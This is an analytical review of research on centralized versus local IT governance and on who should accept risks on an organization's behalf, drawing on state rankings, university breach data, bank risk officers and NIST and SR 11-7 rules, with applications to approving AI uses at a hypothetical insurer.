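Sambamurthy and Zmud used case studies of eight large companies to explain why some choose central control over infrastructure, IT use and project management while others choose local control or a split. In a reanalysis by Denford and colleagues, one company centralized all three activities and three decentralized all three. The other four had a federal structure that divided control, with infrastructure managed at the center and IT use managed outside it. Only one of those four kept project management at corporate level.

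All eight companies were strong performers, so the cases don't show which arrangement works best. Suppose 80% of centralized companies do well and only 20% of decentralized ones do. A researcher who visits only successful companies will still find some of each, and will miss the many decentralized companies that failed. Counting the companies in each group doesn't help either, because the researchers chose which companies to study. Three decentralized successes against one centralized success may only reflect that choice.

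Three strong performers in these cases decentralized all of their IT, so central control isn't necessary for a large company to run IT well. They did so in the late 1980s and 1990s, when cheap desktop computers made local control attractive, and it might be harder now.

Peterson and colleagues did roughly the reverse in 1998 and 1999. They studied how well six large Dutch financial companies, five insurers and one bank, performed when all had a divided federal arrangement. They interviewed chief executives, IT managers and business managers, six or seven people in each company, and checked the interviews against internal documents and outside reports, so the study did not rely on one CIO's opinion.

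The six companies all left infrastructure to corporate IT, but two had high IT performance, two moderate and two low. Peterson and colleagues conclude that a federal arrangement improves performance only if the people who hold different decision rights have ways to coordinate. All six companies had formal committees and similar structures, so having them couldn't explain the differences. In the two best performers, business and IT managers also talked regularly outside the committees and understood each other's plans. In the two worst, political conflicts had made these managers increasingly distrustful of each other.

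The conclusion rather underplays another difference between the six companies. Business managers led both the choice of applications and their development in the two high performers, while divisional IT managers led both in the two low performers. In the two moderate performers, business managers led one and divisional IT managers the other. So performance rose with the authority of business managers as well as with the quality of coordination. Six companies aren't enough to separate these explanations, and the two may be connected, since business managers who have to make IT decisions have a reason to learn about IT. The companies' strategies also differed, with the high performers trying to innovate and serve customers better and the low performers mostly trying to run existing operations cheaply.

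This suggests that the insurer with the claims assistant needs to do more than assign use approval to the center and model changes to the household division. If the chief operating officer and the claims technology manager never speak, nobody may notice that a series of small approved changes has turned a drafting assistant into a different kind of tool.

### Central control and rankings among US states

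Comparing arrangements properly requires both organizations that did well and organizations that did badly. Denford and colleagues found both among the US states, which have broadly similar governments but give their CIOs very different powers. Their data on authority come from a survey published in 2005 by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, which 45 of the 50 states answered.

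The survey covered twelve areas, such as budgeting, hiring and privacy policy. In each one, a state's CIO might have the power to recommend what agencies should do, to approve what they do, or to manage the work directly. Denford and colleagues gave a third of a point for each power, so a CIO with all three got a full point. They then looked for areas whose scores tended to rise and fall together. Eight of the twelve fell into three groups that roughly match Sambamurthy and Zmud's three activities:

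- infrastructure, made up of architecture and standards, IT policy and privacy policy
- IT use, made up of hiring, personnel policy and budgeting
- project management, made up of planning and project management

After adjusting for population, they classed a state as centralized on a function if it scored above the median and decentralized if it scored below. Each state therefore has one of eight combinations of these classifications.

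The Center for Digital Government, a research organization, ranked the states in 2006 on how well they used technology and published only the top 25. Denford and colleagues used only this list to measure performance, counting the states on it as high performers and the rest as low performers.

They analyzed the combinations with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding sets of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. Its main statistic here is consistency, the share of cases with a given set of conditions that also have the outcome. For example, 16 states centralized both infrastructure and IT use, and 14 of these made the top 25, so the consistency is 14/16 = 0.875. The usual minimum is 0.75, and a stricter standard is 0.8.

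Every pair of centralized functions met the stricter standard. Consistency was 0.875 for IT use with project management and 0.833 for infrastructure with project management. Of the 17 states that decentralized both infrastructure and IT use, 14 missed the list, a consistency of 0.824. The same was true of states that decentralized both IT use and project management.

These figures overlap a lot because a state that centralized all three functions counts toward all three successful pairs. The individual combinations in Denford and colleagues' data are easier to interpret.

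| Functions centralized | States | In the top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 11 |
| Infrastructure and IT use | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure and project management | 5 | 4 |
| IT use and project management | 3 | 3 |
| IT use only | 3 | 2 |
| Infrastructure only | 1 | 0 |
| Project management only | 1 | 0 |
| None | 16 | 3 |

Of the 24 states that centralized at least two functions, 21 (88%) made the top 25, compared with 5 of the other 21 states (24%). A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. Complete centralization had no visible advantage over centralizing two functions, since 11 of the 13 completely centralized states made the top 25, as did 10 of the 11 that centralized two functions.

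The six federal states, which centralized infrastructure but not IT use, split between high and low performance. Denford and colleagues conclude that states with this arrangement do well when project management is also central and badly when it isn't. The first half of that claim is based on five states, four of which made the list, and the second half on Florida alone. Three of Sambamurthy and Zmud's four federal companies had the same combination as Florida and did well, so it would be rash to avoid that combination on this evidence.

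### Problems with the state comparison

Whether a state ranked in the top 25 is a crude measure of performance. It treats the first and 25th states as equals but separates the 25th from the 26th, even if they were almost tied. The ranking combined 70 measures of service delivery, architecture and infrastructure, collaboration, and leadership. Some of these could favor centralized states almost by definition, because a state with a single architecture can more easily show that it has a good one. The ranking also relied on a questionnaire that each state's governor and CIO filled in together, although the Center for Digital Government evaluated the answers.

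The coding also has two apparent inconsistencies. The data table lists 26 of the 45 states as high performers, one too many for a top-25 list. Denford and colleagues describe Minnesota's CIO as having full powers in eleven of the twelve areas, but the table lists the state's infrastructure as decentralized, which the population adjustment might explain. Neither inconsistency changes the overall result much. Correcting one state's ranking would still leave at least 20 high performers among the 24 more centralized states, and Minnesota is in that group either way.

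The study's measure of authority is a bigger concern. It gives a third of a point each to the power to recommend, which is an input right, and the power to approve, which is a decision right. In eleven of the twelve areas, Maine's CIO could approve agencies' practices but had no other powers. Denford and colleagues treat this as significant decentralization. Under Fama and Jensen's division of a decision into steps, however, Maine's agencies managed their own IT while the center kept the right to ratify, which is a decision right. The study therefore compares how much the CIO's office did more than who had the final word. An organization whose central office approves AI uses that the divisions propose and run would look decentralized on this scale.

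State size might also explain some of the gap. The states that centralized all three functions include California, Texas, New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, while those that centralized none include Wyoming, Vermont, Delaware and North Dakota. Large states can afford more specialists and more ambitious online services whoever is in charge. Adjusting the authority scores for population didn't make the two groups similar in size. In 2005, all 24 of the more centralized states had over two million residents, while 14 of the other 21 had fewer. Without those 14 the gap is still wide, with successes in 21 of the 24 more centralized states and 2 of the remaining 7. But this comparison depends on only seven decentralized states, and the data include no small states that centralized.

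The comparison also can't show whether centralization improved performance. A governor may give more power to a CIO whose department is already doing well, or a well-run state may be good at both central coordination and digital services. *An argument for centralization of IT governance in the public sector* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2015), an earlier version of the work, calls it "unmistakable" that centralized arrangements yield better outcomes than decentralized ones. In Brookings' *Idea to retire* (2016), James Denford argued that governments should give up decentralized IT governance altogether. The 2020 article is more careful, and warns against applying the results to companies or to other countries' governments. That caution seems right. The study gives a fairly good reason to think that weak central IT offices and poor digital performance occurred together in US states around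 2005, but much less reason to think that any particular state would have improved by centralizing.

### Why states and companies might differ

Denford and colleagues see a conflict between their results and Sambamurthy and Zmud's, because decentralized companies performed well and decentralized states mostly didn't. Case selection explains part of this conflict. Sambamurthy and Zmud looked only at successful companies, three of which were decentralized, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often decentralization fails. A study of only successful states would also have found decentralized ones, since North Dakota, Nebraska and Washington made the top 25 without centralizing any of the three functions.

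There may still be a real difference between states and companies. A company short of skilled IT staff can raise salaries, but a state has to follow civil service rules and fixed pay grades. Many states therefore rely on contractors, who leave when a project ends, so work is less continuous and needs more coordination. States also serve several goals that often conflict, and their failures become public, which makes managers cautious. Denford and colleagues suggest that central project management helps a state compensate for its lack of control over hiring. This is plausible, although the three states that centralized infrastructure and IT use but left project management to agencies also made the top 25.

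Technology had changed too. Sambamurthy and Zmud's cases date from the desktop computer era, and the states' data from the return to central systems. Denford relies heavily on this point in an essay for Brookings and expects cloud computing to push authority further toward the center. But changes in technology don't explain why the states' results differ from Weill's, since the two datasets are only about three years apart. Sharing technology also doesn't settle who should decide how to use it, because a company can buy one language model for everyone and still let each division choose its own uses.

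A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different kinds of success. Weill found looser control among companies that led on revenue growth and more centralized control among those that led on profit. A state government tries to provide reliable services to everyone at a reasonable cost, which is closer to what the profit leaders were doing than to growing revenue by inventing products faster than competitors. If so, the two results conflict less than they seem to, and a company with fixed pay scales, many contractors and little need to experiment might learn more from the states than from a fast-growing competitor.

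## Under what conditions does local or central authority work better?

Weill's profit leaders and growth leaders divided authority over IT differently, which suggests that the right arrangement depends on a company's circumstances. Researchers have concentrated on four: who has the relevant knowledge, how closely units' systems depend on each other, how standardized those systems are, and how fast the business environment changes. Much of this research examines which arrangements companies choose without measuring how well they work. Companies may make the same choice because they have learned what works or because they copy each other, so an arrangement's popularity is only weak evidence that it works well.

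### One company, several arrangements

*Examining the Emergence of Hybrid IS Governance Solutions* (Brown, 1997) studied a Fortune 500 company that had let all its business units develop their own systems for almost a decade. The company had recently switched to a hybrid, in which some units kept this authority and others didn't. Brown interviewed and surveyed IT executives and other managers to find out what distinguished the units. Local development suited units that made decisions informally, had a lot of autonomy, competed by offering something distinctive, and worked in an unstable industry.

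A unit could still end up with a different arrangement from the one these features predicted if executives thought its IT capabilities were poor and the culture accepted changes of structure. One company can't show how common this is. Peterson and colleagues also cite Brown and Magill (1998), *Reconceptualizing the Context-Design Issue for the Information Systems Function*, for the finding that companies adopt a federal arrangement when they pursue several competing objectives.

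*Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms* (McElheran, 2014) used 1998 data to examine who could buy IT systems at about 6,700 plants belonging to more than 3,000 US manufacturing firms. Most of the firms combined central and local authority, letting some plants buy their own systems and making the decision elsewhere for others.

Authority can also vary between applications in the same unit. *Horizontal Allocation of Decision Rights for On-Premise Applications and Software-as-a-Service* (Winkler and Brown, 2013) compares applications that a company runs itself with those it rents from a supplier over the internet. A later paper cites it for the point that authority over cloud applications often doesn't follow the company's overall arrangement. An insurer may therefore describe its IT as centralized while its divisions control many rented tools.

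### Who has the relevant knowledge

Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts that companies will delegate decisions where local managers know things that headquarters doesn't. McElheran found that plants with such an advantage were more likely to make their own IT purchasing decisions. So were plants that contributed a large share of the firm's sales, where a badly adapted system would cost the firm most. Diversified firms also delegated more.

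Larger firms delegated less, which is harder to explain, because their headquarters have more information to process and might be expected to delegate more. McElheran suggests that conflicts of interest between headquarters and local managers may be part of the reason.

Technology can change who has the knowledge. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, distinguishes tools that help people solve problems themselves from tools that make it easier to ask someone else. Its theory predicts that the first kind will decentralize authority and the second will centralize it. In American and European manufacturing firms, plant managers had more autonomy where they had enterprise resource planning software, which brings together a company's operating data. Production workers had more autonomy where they had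 computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Language models could shift authority in either direction, since the same model can explain a policy clause to an adjuster or summarize a thousand claims for the chief operating officer.

None of this shows that matching authority to knowledge improves results. Tiwana and Kim's *Discriminating IT Governance* (2015) comes closer, with data from 105 US firms. It examines knowledge outside a department's own specialty, such as what IT staff know about the business or line managers know about technology. The outcome is strategic agility, their term for how adept a firm is at using IT to exploit new opportunities.

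Two summaries from a Temple University course, Zhang's *Week8* and Wu's *Week 8 Reading Summary*, describe the design. In each firm, a senior IT manager answered questions about governance and knowledge, while a line manager rated agility. This avoids a problem with Weill's survey, in which the same CIO both described the arrangement and rated it.

Tiwana and Kim start from Jensen and Meckling's advice to let business departments decide on applications and IT staff decide on infrastructure. They argue that local control of applications makes a firm more agile only if the IT department knows the business, and that central control of infrastructure does so only if line managers know the technology. The data supported both predictions, though agility was measured by one manager's opinion in each firm. A firm that assigns the decision to the better-informed side may therefore gain little if the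 other side doesn't understand that side's work.

Knowledge also seems to matter within individual projects. In *Knowledge-Governance Fit in Systems Development Projects*, Tiwana (2008) studied 89 projects, each at a different firm, and found that they performed better when the people with the relevant knowledge held the decision rights. The decision rights that affected efficiency differed from those that affected effectiveness, so a project could assign authority well for one and badly for the other.

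### How closely systems depend on each other

Airbus is a common example of too little coordination. Two of its plants used incompatible versions of the CATIA design software. According to a press report that McElheran cites, this delayed the A380 airliner by two years and cost $6.1 billion in lost profits. McElheran also writes that when a central system doesn't suit a unit's work, the unit may have to reorganize around it, or employees may abandon it and do the work by hand. Some accounts partly blame the difficulty of integrating IT across a large organization for the collapse of FoxMeyer and TriValley Growers.

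In McElheran's data, firms centralized purchasing more where coordination was more valuable. The 2010 version, *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, links central purchasing to plants whose operations depend heavily on each other and to plants that make similar things. This fits part of Alonso and colleagues' theory, but in their model central control does better only if managers also favor their own divisions, a condition McElheran's result doesn't test.

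*Governance and Longevity of Architecturally Embedded Applications* (Akbari, Fürstenau and Winkler, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 916 applications: 225 at a European broadcaster, 498 at a regional German bank, and 193 at a waste and recycling company. The paper places each application on a scale from central to local authority. At the central end, a central IT unit both planned the application and coordinated changes to it, and at the local end a business unit did both. In between, a business unit or an IT unit within the business planned the application, while central IT coordinated the changes.

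Akbari and colleagues then tested three properties of each application. The first, internal modularity, is how far the application consists of standardized parts that users can customize. It is low in closed legacy software and high in desktop and cloud tools. The second, interconnectedness, is the number of other applications it exchanges data with. The third is who typically controls the group of applications around it. The table shows how each property changes the odds of more local authority, meaning the chance that authority is more local divided by the chance that it is not.

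| Change in the application | Broadcaster | Bank | Waste company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step more modular | × 1.40 to 1.92 | × 1.46 | × 2.06 |
| More connections | × 0.75 to 0.77 if they double | × 0.82 if they double | × 0.90 for each one added |
| Surrounding applications one step more local | × 1.73 to 2.30 | × 2.07 | × 1.85 |

For example, if a bank application has an even chance of being above a given point on the scale, making it one step more modular raises that chance to 59%, while doubling its connections lowers it to 45%. Both effects are moderate. In all three companies, applications used by more business units tended to be under more central authority. Ten extra business units using an application lowered the odds of more local authority by about 40% at the broadcaster and 75% at the waste company.

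The modularity result may partly reflect how the scale scores applications. Desktop and cloud tools score highest because ordinary users can adapt them, and they are also the tools a business unit can most easily run without IT staff. The scale therefore measures who can manage an application as much as how its parts fit together.

Modularity might also make local authority more useful. Tiwana and Konsynski (2010), in *Complementarities Between Organizational IT Architecture and Governance Structure*, tested this with data from 223 organizations. Modular architecture helped organizations adapt their IT quickly, which helped them keep it in line with business needs, and decentralized governance strengthened this relationship. This makes sense because a unit gains little from being allowed to change its own system if every change breaks someone else's.

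Standardization can favor either local or central authority, depending on what is standardized. If systems connect through standard interfaces, units can choose their own applications with less risk to others. But if the units all do the same work, one central choice will probably suit them all. Insurers often have both kinds of standardization, with similar claims processes in every division and standard ways to exchange data.

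### How quickly conditions change

A fast-changing business seems to need local authority, because headquarters may react too slowly. In the Fortune 500 company Brown studied, an unstable industry favored local development. But Xue, Ray and Gu (2011), in *Environmental Uncertainty and IT Infrastructure Governance*, found a more complicated pattern among business units of Fortune 1000 companies. As uncertainty rose from low to moderate, companies tended to move infrastructure decisions to the units, but as it rose further, they tended to move them back to headquarters.

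Xue and colleagues argue that authority returns to the center under very uncertain conditions because coordination becomes more valuable and it becomes harder to hold local managers to the company's interests. If sales collapse in a calm market, headquarters can reasonably suspect a bad decision, but in a chaotic market the manager may just have been unlucky. The earlier paper *A Moral Hazard Perspective on Environmental Uncertainty and IT Governance* (Xue, Ray and Gu, 2008) derives the pattern from this second reason and finds it at 455 business sites. The relationship also depends on how much a unit's business differs from that of its headquarters.

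These papers explain where companies put authority, not where it works best. They also concern infrastructure, so the pattern may not hold for applications. A more recent article in the European Journal of Information Systems, *IT architecture flexibility and IT governance decentralisation* (2020), examines competitive performance and finds that decentralized governance is more valuable when a company's environment is highly varied. A varied environment may still change slowly. For example, an insurer might sell travel policies in thirty countries whose markets change little from year to year.

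### Does a good match improve results?

If the right arrangement depends on circumstances, companies whose arrangement fits their circumstances should do better than those whose arrangement doesn't. Gu, Xue and Ray (2008), in *IT Governance and IT Investment Performance*, tested this on Fortune 1000 firms. They used a statistical model to predict the appropriate arrangement for each business unit, then measured how far the actual one differed. Firms with large mismatches got no benefit from IT investment, while firms with small mismatches got two to three times the benefit that firms with average mismatches did.

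The estimate later fell. *Bin Gu to speak on IT Infrastructure Governance and IT Investment Performance*, a seminar abstract posted by Wattal (2011), reports "limited" benefits for badly matched firms and about twice the average value for well-matched ones. That difference is still much larger than one would expect from moving a few decision rights, and some of it probably reflects other differences between the firms.

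Akbari and colleagues used a similar method for individual applications. They counted an application as a fit if its actual arrangement matched the one their model predicted as most likely. They then measured whether the company retired the application over the next four to five years. At any given time, the broadcaster was 58% less likely to retire an application that fitted, and the bank was 54% less likely. The estimate for the broadcaster is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 80%.

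For the waste company, the study reports a 64% lower "likelihood" of retirement for applications that fit, but this is a reduction in the odds. The company retired 82% of its applications during the period, partly because it introduced a large new system. When retirement is this common, a large fall in the odds is a much smaller fall in probability. If an application that didn't fit had an 85% chance of retirement, a similar one that did fit would have a chance of about 67%.

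The bank's 54% reduction appears only in a model that also accounts for age, documentation, security risk, business function and other differences. In the unadjusted data, the correlation between fit and survival was −0.01, so applications that fitted survived no more often than the others. These adjustments are sensible, but the result depends on having chosen the right ones.

A more basic problem with both studies is that the model learns the "right" arrangement from what companies already do. An application fits if it has the arrangement its company usually gives to similar ones, so if the company usually chooses the wrong arrangement, the applications that fit are the misassigned ones. At the waste company, only 32% of applications fitted, more likely because the model described the company poorly than because the company misassigned two-thirds of its applications.

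Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a long system lifespan isn't always good. An organization may keep an outdated system because it is too expensive to remove. If an AI system treats customers badly, retiring it early would be better.

### Trouble can cause centralization

Organizations often choose their structures in response to performance. If headquarters takes over struggling units, central control will look worse than it is. Suppose a company has 60 sound divisions, where 80% of IT projects succeed under local control, and 40 troubled ones, where 50% do. Suppose also that central control would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points in every division.

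Headquarters takes over 30 of the troubled divisions and 10 of the sound ones. The centralized divisions average a success rate of 67.5%, and the local ones average 75%. A researcher who compared them would conclude that centralization lowers success by 7.5 points, when it raises success by 10.

Brown's case shows how this could happen, since a perceived weakness in a unit's IT could override the arrangement that otherwise suited the unit. Selection also works in the other direction. *Come Together* (Alfaro, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) models a company that buys a supplier, learns how able it is, and then decides whether to delegate to it. If companies delegate to the ablest suppliers, those suppliers will look better than the rest even if delegation has no effect.

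Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for differences they can observe. McElheran matched the purchasing data to the US Census of Manufactures to account for a plant's age, the skills of its workforce, its industry and whether the firm had acquired it. The matching also separates a plant's importance to its firm from the plant's size. Most of the expected patterns held, but McElheran calls them "conditional correlations" because the data can't capture everything that headquarters knows about a plant.

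Researchers can also use fixed effects to compare each unit with itself before and after a change, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a division's location. This doesn't help if the change was a response to trouble that had recently appeared. The method also requires enough changes to study. At the broadcaster, Akbari and colleagues had data from several dates between 2015 and 2020, but authority changed for only four of the 225 applications.

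The researchers measured authority before the applications were retired, but a company might already have decided to retire an application and then moved it to a different owner. They checked for this among the broadcaster's retired applications and found that authority had mostly stayed the same. They had no good way to rule out other kinds of selection, and they say that their methods establish only associations.

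Tiwana and Kim go furthest in separating the effect of a firm's structure from the reasons it chose that structure. They use instrumental variables, which influence the choice of structure but affect the result only through that choice. Suppose an insurer's two divisions have different approval rules only because the insurer acquired one of them from a company that centralized everything. If nothing else about the acquisition affected how well AI projects went, the inherited rule would help isolate the effect of central approval. That is a big assumption, because acquired divisions usually differ in many other ways.

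Tiwana and Kim used several instruments in a two-stage correction, and their predictions about knowledge still held. This makes their study better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of firms. But researchers can't fully verify from data that an instrument affects the outcome only through governance, and 105 firms is a small sample for a method that usually makes estimates less precise.

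These studies would be hard to combine in a meta-analysis because some measure the value of IT investment, while others measure managers' ratings of agility, the survival of applications, or only who decides. Of the four conditions, interdependence has the strongest evidence as a predictor of what companies do, but the evidence for improving results is somewhat stronger for knowledge. The effect of a fast-changing environment is the least certain.

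### From software to AI use approval

None of these studies examined approval of AI uses, so applying them to AI is an inference. Because use approval covers a purpose and not a piece of software, the conditions have to be judged for each proposed use.

Suppose all three of the insurer's divisions use one assistant, with the same instructions and the same store of customer records. The travel division wants the assistant to read medical notes so that it can assess claims for canceled trips. Staff in motor claims might then be able to retrieve those notes from the shared store. Because the use affects several divisions through shared systems, the center should probably decide whether to allow it, even though the travel division understands the claims best.

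Suppose the travel division wants a separate tool that reads public flight data and drafts messages about delays for six employees to check. Because the tool has few connections and one set of users, the findings on interdependence give little reason to involve the center. The head of the division could approve it, as long as someone else proposed it.

The insurer can partly choose which of these situations it is in by giving each division its own data store, instructions and permissions on the shared model. One division's use is then less likely to affect another's, and Tiwana and Konsynski's result suggests that local authority would be more valuable. This separation might cost less than sending every request through a central office. The center would still need to approve uses that cross the boundaries between divisions.

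Organizations could also use an AI system's connections to other systems as a practical trigger for central approval. An assistant that reads a claim file and drafts a summary may be suitable for local approval, but an agent that can also use the payment, complaints and fraud systems affects people in several departments. No study supports a specific limit on the number of connections, and one connection to the payment system probably matters more than ten to public websites.

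An organization that follows the software evidence too closely could give too much weight to ease of use. A chatbot subscription looks like the desktop and cloud tools that business units tend to control, since employees can adapt it without help from IT. But an employee could use it to decide which claimants to investigate. Easy setup is a reason to think a unit can manage a tool, but some uses of the tool could still cause harm.

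Tiwana and Kim's findings suggest that the insurer should train whichever side doesn't decide in the other side's work. If divisions approve their own uses, the central AI team needs to understand claims well enough to give useful advice. If the central team approves uses of the shared model, claims managers need to know how language models fail, or their proposals will leave out what the approver most needs to know.

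The speed of AI development could favor local approval, because a central list of permitted uses quickly goes out of date. But it could also favor central approval, if nobody can tell whether a bad result came from a careless division or an unpredictable model. Xue and colleagues measured uncertainty in companies' business environments, not in the technology, so their curve can't show which effect is stronger.

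The insurer could learn more from an experiment in which it randomly assigned some requests to the divisions and others to the center, using only requests that either could safely approve. After a year, it could compare delays, reversals and customer complaints. Random assignment would prevent the problem in the example of the 100 divisions, because neither past trouble nor a division's ability would affect who decided. The results would apply only to low-risk uses, but those may well make up most of the requests.

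## Who should be able to accept a risk on the organization's behalf?

The head of the insurer's household division decided that underpaying 12 in every 2,000 customers was acceptable. The division head understands household claims but has a reason to tolerate these errors, because each one saves the division money. Suppose a second reviewer would cost €8,000 for every 2,000 claims and catch 9 of the 12 errors, each of which underpays a customer by €1,500. The division would pay €8,000 for the reviewer and €13,500 more in claims, so it would be €21,500 worse off unless it also avoided complaints or penalties.

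The most relevant evidence on who should accept risks comes from cybersecurity and banking. Universities that made IT decisions centrally had fewer security breaches, and banks had lower risk when their risk officers had more standing. But neither finding shows that a central risk officer, who works for the organization, would protect people outside it.

### Central decisions and security breaches

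In *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020) compared 504 US universities and colleges over four years. Those with more centralized IT decisions had fewer breaches. Centralization helped more at institutions with more varied computing systems, and the relationship was strongest in public universities and those that did a lot of research.

Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), a summary from the business school where two of the three researchers work, offers two explanations. A single department can rarely afford its own security specialist, but a central office can hire one for everybody. It can also warn every department as soon as it finds a weakness in one. Specialists are probably most valuable when they have many different systems to protect, which would explain why varied systems increased the benefit.

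Research on competitive performance seemed to favor local authority where there was more variety, although it studied variety in business environments, not in computers. Both results could be right, since an organization that lets its units choose their own systems may adapt faster but also be easier to break into. Liu and colleagues describe their findings as such a trade-off, between local flexibility and security rules that apply to everyone.

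Security also differs from most software choices because one unit's mistake can hurt all the others. If each of a university's ten departments has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the university has about an 18% chance of at least one. A department that skips a security update gets all of the convenience, but the whole university shares any resulting lawsuits and bad publicity.

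It is harder to say whether centralization caused the difference. Liu and colleagues did not use data from the same year to explain breaches, because a university may spend heavily on security right after an attack, and the spending would then look like a cause of the attack. Their results also held under other statistical models. But universities that take security seriously may be more likely to centralize. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), an earlier version of the study, corrected for self-selection in the choice to outsource security, but not in the choice to centralize.

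Differences in detection could bias the comparison the other way, because a central office may notice breaches that a small department would miss. Centralized universities would then look less secure than they are.

The study also measures who makes IT decisions in general, of which accepting a known risk is only one. Central offices may have prevented breaches by standardizing software or installing updates promptly, without anyone refusing a risk a department wanted to take. The study is therefore better evidence for shared security services than for a central right to accept AI risks.

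### Powerful risk officers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked more directly at the people who control risk. They studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used each company's public filings for 1999 to 2007 to build a Risk Management Index from five items, three about the chief risk officer (CRO) and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

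| Item in the index | Average across companies and years |
|---|---|
| The CRO is an executive officer | 51.9% |
| The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 19.5% |
| The CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 32.4% |
| At least one outside director on the risk committee has banking experience | 23.2% |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 46.2% |

The researchers combined the items with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the data. This saved them from choosing the weights, but it gives weight to items that tend to vary together, whether or not those items do much to control risk.

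Companies that scored high on the index in 2006 did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities at the center of the crisis, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans. Option prices also implied that investors expected their shares to be less volatile. Their share returns were only weakly better.

Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the companies from 2000 to 2008 and compared each one with itself as its index changed. They used three measures of risk:

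- tail risk, which is how much a company's shares lose on average on the stock market's worst days
- downside risk, which they infer from the price of options that pay out when the shares fall
- aggregate risk, which is how much the shares' weekly returns fluctuate relative to the market

A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with falls the following year of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, 0.43 in downside risk and 0.6 in aggregate risk. These differences are large for a measure built from job titles, pay and committee meetings, and I expect they partly reflect something else about the companies.

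A company with a cautious culture may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, which would exaggerate the benefit of the risk officer. The bias could also run the other way, because a company with riskier business may invest more in controlling it. Ellul and Yerramilli try to address both problems by using data on each company from at least three years earlier to isolate changes in the index that current risk didn't cause, and the results held. Even so, a new chief executive who wanted a safer bank might promote the risk officer and cut risky lending at the same time, and older data may not separate the effects of the two changes.

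The pay figures are also rough. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the CRO's actual pay was available in about a fifth of cases. For a CRO outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. When a company reported no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay if they had it. They argue that these assumptions make a benefit harder to find, and their results were stronger when they scored companies without a reported CRO as zero.

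### Standing is different from centralization

The bank study compares companies whose central risk function was strong with companies where it was weak. None of the five items records whether a trading desk, a subsidiary or headquarters decides which risks to take, so the study is not evidence for centralizing those decisions. A company could send every decision to a central office too junior to refuse anything, or leave most decisions to its business units and have a powerful risk officer inspect them.

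Freddie Mac, the US mortgage company, shows what can happen when a risk officer lacks power. Before the financial crisis, its risk manager, David Andrukonis, tried to warn senior management about subprime and other risky mortgages. He couldn't restrain the executives because he only had a right to give input, which they could ignore.

The study also measures standing better than independence. Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether the main management committee on risk reported to the board or to the chief executive, but they used this only in an alternative index because the filings often didn't disclose it.

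The main index also excludes whether a company has a CRO, again because disclosure was patchy. The study therefore gives little reason to think creating the job is enough. Ellul and Yerramilli explain that risk controls might make no difference because traders can change a bank's positions faster than anyone can review them, and because their bonuses may be large enough to make them look for ways around the rules. An AI risk officer could face the same difficulty if teams can connect an agent to new tools in an afternoon.

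### The official who signs for a government system

US federal agencies use a different model, the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2018), which other organizations may adopt voluntarily. The framework requires a senior official to judge whether a system's security and privacy risk is acceptable. This person, whom NIST calls the *authorizing official*, can formally take responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk. The purpose of the requirement is accountability, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page.

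The official bases the decision on an authorization package, which contains an executive summary, the system's security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones. The people who run and test the system have separate roles, including system owner and control assessor (NIST, 2024). This resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of proposal from approval, with the tester as a third party.

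*Security Authorization*, from the security company Tenable, reproduces an older version of the rule that is more specific about who should sign. Authorizing officials either oversee the system's budget or take responsibility for the work it supports. They must also be federal employees, so an agency can't leave the decision to a contractor.

Under that older rule, a senior manager with a stake in the system, rather than a security specialist, accepts the risk. Someone who answers for the agency's work has to weigh the harm from a failure against the harm from not having the system, while a security specialist may think mostly about failure. But a manager who badly needs the system may be too willing to sign. A busy official may also sign a long package unread, which leaves the real authority with whoever wrote the summary.

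The framework also covers safeguards that several systems share, such as a common login service. Under CSF Tools' *CA-6*, one senior official authorizes the shared safeguard for other systems to use. The official responsible for each system then accepts that system's reliance on the safeguard before authorizing the system to operate. Agencies must also renew authorizations at intervals they choose.

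In an organization where several divisions use one language model, a central executive could accept the risks of the model and its common filters, and each division head could accept the additional risks of the division's own use. The division head would still have to check that the filters are adequate for that use, because a filter that works well for drafting emails might miss most of the errors that matter in a medical claim.

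NIST's rules establish who is responsible, but they are not evidence that naming one official prevents failures. Naming one does make it harder for people to claim afterward that somebody else had accepted the risk. Clear responsibility also matters when an organization accepts risk by exempting a system from a safeguard, as chief AI officers at US agencies can do with waivers.

### Independent challenge at banks

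Bank regulators developed another approach for the risk that a bank's quantitative models, such as those that score loan applicants, are wrong or that staff misuse them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance made business units generally responsible for their own model risk. Each model had an owner who answered for its use and performance, within policies that the board or its delegates approved.

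The owner also had to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who could get problems fixed. The regulators said that challengers need incentives to find problems, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and supported by the bank's pay practices. They also need the technical competence to understand the model, and influence, which comes from formal authority, stature in the organization and support from senior managers.

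Influence distinguishes effective challenge from advice. The 2011 guidance called for risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, so they held part of the decision right even though the business unit owned the risk. They could also temporarily waive the usual validation, but other controls, such as deadlines and limits on use, were supposed to apply. Internal auditors checked whether these staff had the right incentives and skills, without repeating their work.

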